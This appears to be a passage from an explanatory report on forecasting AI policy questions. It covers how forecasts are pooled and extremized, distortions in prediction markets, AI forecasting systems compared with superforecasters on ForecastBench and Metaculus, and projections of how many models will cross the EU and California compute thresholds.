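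Bayes' rule shows how the second argument works. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 20%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30%, a likelihood ratio of 1.71. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds by 1.71 twice and get 42%. Any average of the two forecasts gives 30%, which reflects only one piece of evidence.

In this case the pooled forecast should rise, even though it is below 50%. Raising the odds of 30% to the power 1.5 would instead lower the forecast to 22%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the same point with rain. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the correction should move the forecast toward 100%.

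So extremizing needs a base rate. For the bill with forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%, a forecaster could use the 12% of state AI bills that became law in the count described earlier. Its odds are 0.136. Divide the pooled odds by the base-rate odds, raise the result to the power 1.5, and multiply by the base-rate odds again:

0.136 × (0.347/0.136)^1.5 = 0.55, or about 36%

The same three opinions and the same exponent give 17% when the starting point is 50% and 36% when it is the 12% base rate. The higher figure is better only if the three people started from about 12%.

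Extremizing is justified when forecasters are individually well calibrated and hold different information. It is harder to justify if they have already seen one another's forecasts, and unjustified if they are overconfident. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, under its model of how forecasters share information, a small push toward the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt, though it can still hurt on a particular question. Extremizing also requires choosing an exponent, which the blog post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives as a reason for skepticism. The safest practice is to fit the exponent on older resolved questions and then not change it.

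### Track records, Delphi rounds and test questions

A plain mean gives the best and worst forecasters equal influence. The Good Judgment Project instead gave each person a weight from 0.1 to 1 based on past Brier scores, then raised it to the fourth power, so the most accurate forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the least accurate. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the project, writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a record of about twenty questions was enough to be useful. He adds that self-rated experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than other forecasters, and that accurate forecasters tended to update often and in small steps.

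Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, measures experts' accuracy without waiting for their forecasts to resolve. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the organizer mixes the real questions with test questions from the experts' field whose answers are already on record. An AI policy panel might have to estimate how many AI bills a given state enacted last year, with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine each expert's weight in the pooled forecast. The calibration score is high if the true answers fall inside an expert's ranges about as often as they should. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by giving very wide ones.

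Suppose the people who said 10%, 20% and 60% got weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their answers to the test questions. The weighted mean would be 6 + 6 + 6 = 18%. With the weights reversed, it would be 43%. Because a few test questions can change the result this much, they have to test the right skill. Someone who knows last year's bill counts may have no idea what a governor will do next month. The procedure also takes a lot of work from the experts and the organizer.

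The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, lets panelists learn from one another without meeting. Each panelist privately gives an estimate with reasons. The organizer shares these anonymously, everyone revises, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. In the bill example, the panelist at 60% might explain that the governor's staff helped draft the text, and the other two might move up to 30% and 40%. If the first panelist then moved down to 50% after reading their reasons, the mean would rise from 30% to 40%.

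Panelists may converge because they want to agree. Hiding names reduces the influence of the most senior person but not of the majority. Tournament evidence so far favors interaction, since Tetlock and colleagues found that people working together beat people working alone. After several Delphi rounds, the panelists share most of their information, so there is less reason to extremize the result (move it closer to 0 or 1).

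### How a market price forms

Traders set the price in a market, so no organizer has to choose a formula. On Kalshi, a trader either posts an offer and waits or accepts someone else's. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the offers six days before the release of US inflation figures for April 2025. A contract paying $1 if prices rose by more than 0.3% that month cost 32 cents, and the opposite contract cost 72 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.04 for a certain payment of $1. The extra four cents is the spread between buying and selling prices. The last trade had been at 28 cents, so Kalshi's site displayed a 28% chance. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents.

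A market price can also differ from the average belief. Suppose the three people who forecast 10%, 20% and 60% each have $100 and spend it all on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price settles at 33 cents, where the optimist's $100 buys 300 Yes contracts and the other two spend $200 on 300 No contracts at 67 cents. If the optimist had $400 instead, the price would rise to 60 cents, where the optimist would expect no profit from buying more. If all three had equal money and bet more cautiously, to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price would be 30 cents, the same as the mean forecast.

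Outsiders can't see traders' beliefs or budgets. Bürgi and colleagues cite the economist Charles Manski's result that, if traders stake their whole budgets, a price of *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². A price of 60 cents could therefore go with an average belief anywhere from 36% to 84%.

### What distorts a price

**Thin trading.** The median Kalshi contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data drew $8,982 in total, even after they dropped contracts below $1,000. In the 2024 US elections, markets did better against poll-based models when more money was at stake. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored both every day for the last month of the campaign. In the national race, the four markets without a low betting limit had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 (lower is better), against 0.241 to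 0.252 for the three models. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. But in 24 House districts where Kalshi's contracts drew under $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241 and the FiveThirtyEight model 0.192.

The presidential comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The markets gave Trump better odds than the models did, and he won, but every daily score in the national race depends on that one result. Crane and Strumpf's data on who traded are more informative. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Yet among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the side they took had no relation to how their neighborhoods voted. People who traded only once did seem to bet on the candidate they liked. A market can therefore draw on an unrepresentative crowd and still be accurate if enough of the money belongs to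 people who care only about being right.

Trading fees can leave small errors in a market's price. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged the person accepting an offer 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price. That comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, so a trader who thinks the true chance is 51% won't buy, and the price stays a point too low if the trader is right. On a 5-cent contract the fee is a third of a cent, but that is nearly 7% of the stake. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* models a market where the price would equal the true probability without fees. In that model, fees on winnings generally move the price away from the true probability, while equal trading fees on both sides of the contract don't.

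Markets can overprice unlikely events that are years away because betting against them ties up money. Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen in the next three years. Buying No at 95 cents earns about 1.7% a year. If a savings account pays more, the trader has no financial reason to buy No, and Yes can stay at 5 cents even if the event is impossible. A platform can weaken this effect by paying interest on stakes. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study of the older InTrade market that found long shots were overpriced well before closing but found no significant errors near the end. The problem is especially severe for questions about AI in the 2030s.

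**Overpriced long shots.** Bürgi and colleagues analyzed 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The error in probability is small. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is two points too high, but buyers lose 40% on average. The pattern appeared in all five volume groups, including the most heavily traded. Their model reproduces the data if traders slightly overrate unlikely events, believing on average that a 5% chance is 9%.

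Two other studies of Kalshi support the same conclusion. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) used 41.6 million trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that bundles of sports results cost more than the separate prices implied, and that the markup grew with the number of results. A 4-cent price on a dramatic AI event is therefore better read as a probability below 4%.

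**Ambiguous rules.** Traders bet on how the platform will settle the question, which may differ from what a planner needs to know. Suppose a governor has a 60% chance of signing an AI bill as passed, a 30% chance of signing a rewritten version, and a 10% chance of vetoing it. If traders see an even chance that the platform will count the rewritten version, the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the governor signs the bill is 75 cents. An agency that would have to enforce either version should plan on a 90% chance of having to do so. The RAISE Act came close to this situation.

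### How accurate pooled polls and markets have been

The best evidence on pooling comes from the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, describes how the competing teams recruited thousands of people, asked them roughly 100 questions a year, and sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator. A passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the project's margin over the control group's simple average at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

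Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. Statistical methods for combining forecasts, mainly extremizing, added 35% over a plain average. According to the government case study, the algorithms might turn an average of 70% into 90%, which is the same as raising the odds to a power of about 2.6. That exponent is much larger than the 1.5 used for the bill, and it relied on many resolved questions to tune the formula.

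Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested markets directly against polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to one or the other to forecast 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams of up to 15, and competed on Brier scores. The market price beat the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was greatest at the start of long questions. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20%.

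A skeptic could object that the traders and the poll participants were different people with different information in front of them. Dana and colleagues removed that objection by collecting trades and stated beliefs from the same 535 volunteers, on 113 geopolitical questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. These are the Brier scores, converted to the 0-to-1 scale:

| Forecast | Brier score |
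|---|---|
| Plain mean of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| Also extremized, with a power of 2 | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the pooled beliefs | 0.105 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping stale forecasts and weighting forecasters by their record, while extremizing added little. The gap between the pooled beliefs and the market price was small enough that it could have been luck. The average of the two was more accurate than the price alone on 85% of the questions, and its advantage was too consistent to be luck, so the stated beliefs held information that the price did not reflect. Nobody traded for real money in either experiment, and Atanasov acknowledges that thousands of traders with serious money at stake might do better.

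Kalshi and Polymarket now have such traders. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two platforms through the end of 2025. For each topic and each length of time before the outcome, Le estimated what power of the market's odds would match how often events happened. Raising odds to a power is the same operation as extremizing. A power of 1 means that the prices are well calibrated, apart from any tilt toward Yes or No, which the full formula also corrects.

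For political contracts on Kalshi, the odds implied by a price had to be raised to the power 1.83 to match outcomes between two days and a month ahead, so a price of 70 cents a week ahead meant a chance of about 83%. On Polymarket, the power for political contracts averaged 1.45. It was close to 1 for sports contracts in their last two days and below 1 for weather contracts in their last hours, which means the weather prices were too extreme. If a Kalshi contract on an AI bill traded at 20 cents a week before the deadline, the bill's chance would be about 7% using Kalshi's figure and about 12% using Polymarket's.

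It seems reasonable to shift a political price some way from 50%, as that correction does, but not to trust the exact exponent. Many political contracts concern the same few elections, and after allowing for this, Le attributes about half of the raw variation in the estimates to noise. Bürgi and colleagues, who looked only at the last ten days of each contract, also found political prices biased, but couldn't show that the error changed with the price, as it would if prices were too close to 50%. Dana and colleagues found that extremizing market prices didn't improve them. Political contracts on Kalshi had the best Brier score of any topic, 0.119, despite the worst calibration, because their prices separated likely events from unlikely ones well.

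### Scoring forecasters against each other

Every method that uses track records or payouts needs questions that resolve, and some of the most important policy questions never will. A planner might ask how much a licensing law would reduce serious AI incidents, but we can only observe what happens with the law or without it, not both. Comparing forecasts made "if the law passes" and "if it doesn't" doesn't solve this problem. Legislators may be more likely to pass the law when incidents are rising, which would make it look harmful.

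*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. No outcome will settle this question, so to motivate honest work, the method divides accurate forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same. In a randomized experiment on questions that did resolve, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both beat a control group with no accuracy target. The researchers then had superforecasters rank 13 US pandemic policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

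The method rewards forecasters for agreeing, even on a wrong number. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could write zero, copy a figure of 100 million from a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case none of them would gain by deviating alone. The remedy is to include someone the others know to be diligent and to require visible contributions to the discussion.

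Scoring each group against the other's forecast can also discourage members from reporting private knowledge. Suppose both groups put the chance of some AI disaster at 5%, and one member has good evidence for 20%. If that member expects the other group to stay at 5%, reporting 20% brings a penalty of (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, and reporting 5% brings none. This problem is less likely in large groups whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. That calculation fails when the evidence is secret or everyone shares a blind spot.

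The randomized test also can't show that agreement is as reliable a guide for questions about 2050 as for questions about next month. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" to treat warily, although the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for long-run questions. They propose pairing each distant question with a prediction of the other group's answer, and crediting the score on that prediction only if it reduces noise or bias or helps predict things that people can check.

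## Simple models, people and AI systems tested on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, also included short-run questions. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons took part. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compares the participants' forecasts on those 38 questions with two rules that need no judgment, a no-change forecast and a trend extrapolation.

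### Two rules that individuals could not beat

Individual participants did not beat either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Forecasters lose points on such questions mostly by predicting too much change.

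The participants' pooled forecast, the median, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its 84th percentile. There was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and none that it beat the trend line. The trend line did well for a method that takes almost no effort, but the test had only 38 questions, and several of them concerned the same technologies.

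Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

Some of the worst forecasts were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the three tests, MATH has contest problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

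| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect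 optimism about technology as much as knowledge of the subject. Short-run accuracy is also little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe, since it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of risks such as human extinction.

IARPA had already tested how people and statistical models work together in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a part of the competition in which 1,085 volunteers forecast 398 questions over eight months. The system fitted statistical models to questions that came with a numerical history and showed some volunteers the results. Skilled forecasters who saw a model's forecast did better than those who saw only the historical data, and the pooled forecast improved when it included the models. But the models could help only on questions with a data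 series to extend, such as an exchange rate, and not on questions such as whether two governments would sign a treaty.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

Language models can attempt both kinds of question because they can use news and numerical data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an ongoing test of AI forecasters that scores the two kinds separately.

- **Data-series questions.** A program fills in a template from conflict records, economic statistics, share prices or Wikipedia. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over a month's figure.
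- **Platform questions.** These come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting site, and they usually arrive with the platform's current crowd forecast or price attached.

The researchers release a new set every two weeks and include only questions that are still open, so no model can have memorized the answers. In 2024, they gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters as a human baseline. The scores below are Brier scores, and the overall figure is the average of the two columns before it.

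| Forecaster | Data-series questions | Platform questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the 17 models. Its error was 17% larger than the superforecasters' on data-series questions and 45% larger on platform questions, even though it was given the crowd's forecast. The platform scores are less reliable because each is based on only 76 forecasts, and because the researchers scored questions that were still open against the crowd's latest forecast instead of the actual outcome, which rewards people and models for agreeing with the crowd.

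### The claim of parity

By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May. In July the institute announced that a system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecaster median on platform questions. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final forecast.

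The institute also tested whether the leading systems and the superforecasters differed in overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These differences are not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

It makes sense that AI systems caught up with superforecasters on data-series questions first. The institute says these questions mostly require looking up figures and establishing base rates, which language models do well, while platform questions often depend on one-off events. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July. Such leads can disappear, though, as four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March and only one still did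 by mid-April.

Extending a trend line had predicted the timing of parity well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a remaining gap of 0.017 Brier points, and the best models had improved by 0.015 in the previous year. At that pace, they would reach parity in June 2026 on data-series questions and August 2026 on platform questions, both about a month too late. A cruder extrapolation from training compute in the 2024 paper put parity at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its 95% interval ran from about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

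Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, rejects the claim. Its *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the announcement, mainly objects that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, while AI developers have kept improving their systems. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters and the latest AI systems have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts each score for how hard the questions were. The institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July result in his November 19 survey of the field, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

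Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts for about the second half of the nine-day exercise in 2024, so Good Judgment's claim that they worked largely alone is only partly right. But an average of eight people answered each question. Good Judgment writes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that even its smallest projects typically use 16 or more, who also update their forecasts as news arrives. Teamwork and updating both improved accuracy in the IARPA tournament, so the 2024 baseline probably understates what superforecasters can do.

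### Copying the market price

Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may just repeat the prices they see. The managers of ForecastBench had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying the market price is a simple rule, like the no-change forecast, and ForecastBench's scoring makes it easy to see who beats it. The institute measures the difficulty of a platform question by the Brier score of the market price and subtracts that from each forecaster's score, so anyone who submitted the same price would get exactly zero. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, compared the price with the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved platform questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after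 a correction for the number of tests.

Dominus slightly overstates this by describing it as losing to the price the entries were shown. ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, but the forecasters saw one ten days older. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. Even so, about three in four entries on the published leaderboard (204 of 273) did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

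Cassi's system and the superforecasters, the two entries at the center of the argument, came closest to a convincing win. They beat the newer price by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points, respectively. Each lead would be significant if it were the only one tested, and Dominus argues that it is fair to read them that way because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. The argument is reasonable, but the superforecasters' lead rests on 57 questions. If Cassi's lead is real, it also partly answers Good Judgment, since copying that price would have produced no lead over it.

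Most models are a long way from this. The institute runs plain language models, without the tools that entrants add, on the same questions with and without the market price. On ForecastBench's newer scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, reached a similar result across 25 rounds. The models added almost nothing to the price, and larger models did no better, while the superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round they took part in. The preprint dates from June, before Cassi's system took the lead on platform questions.

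The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 on. By Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market without beating it, and wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment also says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% probability while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But when the event happens, a 100% forecast scores only 0.006 Brier points better than a 92% forecast, so it takes many meetings to tell such skill from luck.

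### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs its own contest between people and AI systems and hides the people's forecasts so that bots can't copy them. Each season it separately pools the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten best bots, then compares the two teams on questions that both answered. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that, on average, the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

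| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

Through mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of gaining on the professionals. Metaculus reported that the professionals clearly won on 93 shared questions in the second quarter of that year (p = 0.00001). Most of the gap then disappeared. On 99 shared questions in spring 2026, Metaculus found the professionals ahead on 64%, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals were still ahead in the summer season, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, considers the margin too small to confirm that they were better.

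In spring, the bots did best on the 21 questions that asked for a number, beating the professionals by 3.5 points. They lost by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions. This is consistent with ForecastBench, where AI systems caught up first on data series, but Metaculus warns against reading much into samples this small.

Pooling also helps bots, up to a point. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but the professional and bot teams were nearly tied. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding weaker bots to a team lowers its score. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

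Professional forecasters did much worse than bots on one question from early 2025. Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of that quarter's Quarterly Cup. The professionals put the probability at 0.7% and the bots put it at 81%, and a bot did finish in the top 100. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the professionals had checked the standings, found the site's bots in 277th and 299th place, and assumed they would stay about there. The bots were right partly because they had failed to find the standings, the most relevant evidence, and relied instead on the general idea that AI was improving.

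The professionals tend to expect little change, and this is usually right, since 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the second quarter of 2025 resolved No. They lost so many points on this question because they were extremely confident. The formula gives the bots 475 points for it, which would move the average over 99 questions by almost 5 points, nearly four times the whole gap in spring 2026. If the professionals had said 5%, the bots would have gained 279 points.

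Metaculus lists two more of the bots' biggest wins, and they don't suggest a single remedy. The professionals gave a 6% chance that Chinese youth unemployment would exceed 18% in August 2024, because it had usually fallen at that time of year. The bots gave 62% because they expected July's jump to last, and the rate did exceed 18%. The professionals also gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, because he had gone in the two previous years and was close to President Trump. The bots gave 20% because they found no report that he planned to go, and he did not attend. In both cases the professionals had relied on a past pattern. Metaculus picked these questions for the size of the bots' wins, so they don't show how often such patterns fail.

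In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, people and bots compete individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

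### Few questions about AI governance

These contests offer only indirect guidance to a planner who wants to know whether a legislature will pass an AI bill. Some resolved questions in the 2022 tournament were about AI benchmarks, but most were about energy, weapons and other technologies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticizes ForecastBench for including questions on chess players' ratings and the Metaculus contest for including questions on podcast rankings. Good Judgment makes the same criticism of two of ForecastBench's platform questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Metaculus comes closest to the planner's needs, with law and AI among its 17 categories. One spring question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. But Metaculus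 doesn't report results for those categories separately, and its 99 shared questions would average about six per category.

The platform questions also have more trading behind them than most AI policy questions. Karger and colleagues chose actively traded questions because those tend to be better written, and on about half of them the price is within five points of 0% or 100%. Many state AI bills have no market at all, so an AI system has no price to start from. Plain models without a price scored only 51.5, which suggests that AI forecasts on these bills could be poor, though systems that search the web should do better.

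Most of the resolved questions also had short deadlines. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons. Even if AI systems match the best people on next month's events, these scores don't show whether the systems would be behind or ahead on events in 2030.

AI forecasters are cheaper and faster than teams of superforecasters. Alexander estimates that hiring such a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, which rules it out for an agency that follows hundreds of bills. He adds that researchers still need to learn how far the accuracy of AI systems drops on less conventional questions. His first example is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Questions about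 the effects of an AI law are also conditional.

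## Computing power and the number of large models

Few of the questions in those contests concerned AI governance, but some governance questions have a long data series. One is how many AI models will be large enough to fall under the new laws. Several of these laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so the number of models above that threshold determines regulators' workload.

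The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure and meet extra duties to reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using these powers had 36 people.

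California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year because more models will exceed the threshold over time, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

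### From computing capacity to a count of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold through 2028. They start with all the computation available for AI and work down to individual models:

1. Project the total for each year. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, while Dean's 2024 forecast, which builds up from chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips that go to AI, suggested 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which makes (3 × 3.4 + 6.3)/4, or about 4.1-fold.
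2. Set aside the part that goes into training released models. They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest serves users and runs experiments.
3. Draw the largest model's share of the year's training compute at random, from about 5% to 50%. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.
4. Divide the training compute among size brackets, each covering a factor of ten. Each bracket gets about ten times as much as the one below it, so models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%.
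5. Fill each bracket with models of random sizes until its compute runs out, and count the models above the threshold. Repeat this 1,000 times.

Training all the models released in 2023 took about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 5 × 10²⁵ of that, or 37%. The top bracket got 1.22 × 10²⁶, enough for about eight models averaging 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The median count above 10²⁵ grows by 22 models in 2025 and by 48 in 2028, or almost one a week. If the AI Office's unit stayed at 36 people, it would have about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028.

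The legal workload could differ from the count. The EU doesn't regulate models that companies offer only elsewhere, such as in China, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, writes that the act may also cover models a company never releases. Some of the work will also arrive at once, because models that were on the market before August 2025 come under the act in August 2027, according to the European Commission. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, so the unit could gain a few dozen models in one month, a jump that a growth curve would not show.

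Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest to date. The median count then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. A rough calculation shows why the count doesn't depend on total compute. If sizes in the top bracket spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model is about 39% as large as the largest. The bracket holds 90% of the year's training compute, so it contains about 0.9/(0.39*s*), or 2.3/*s*, models, where *s* is the largest model's share. At 16%, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, that gives about 15 models. A steady count would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but models would drop out of oversight as larger ones appeared, without having become any safer.

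### A second projection and the counts so far

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of the largest training run by multiplying the cost of the largest training cluster by the computing power a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other models are distributed below that maximum roughly as in past years. In the middle scenario, spending on the largest cluster roughly triples every year to reach $200 billion by 2030, and the number of notable models (those that set records, cost a lot, draw many users or citations, or have historical importance) grows by 18% a year.

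| End of year | Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁵ | Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |

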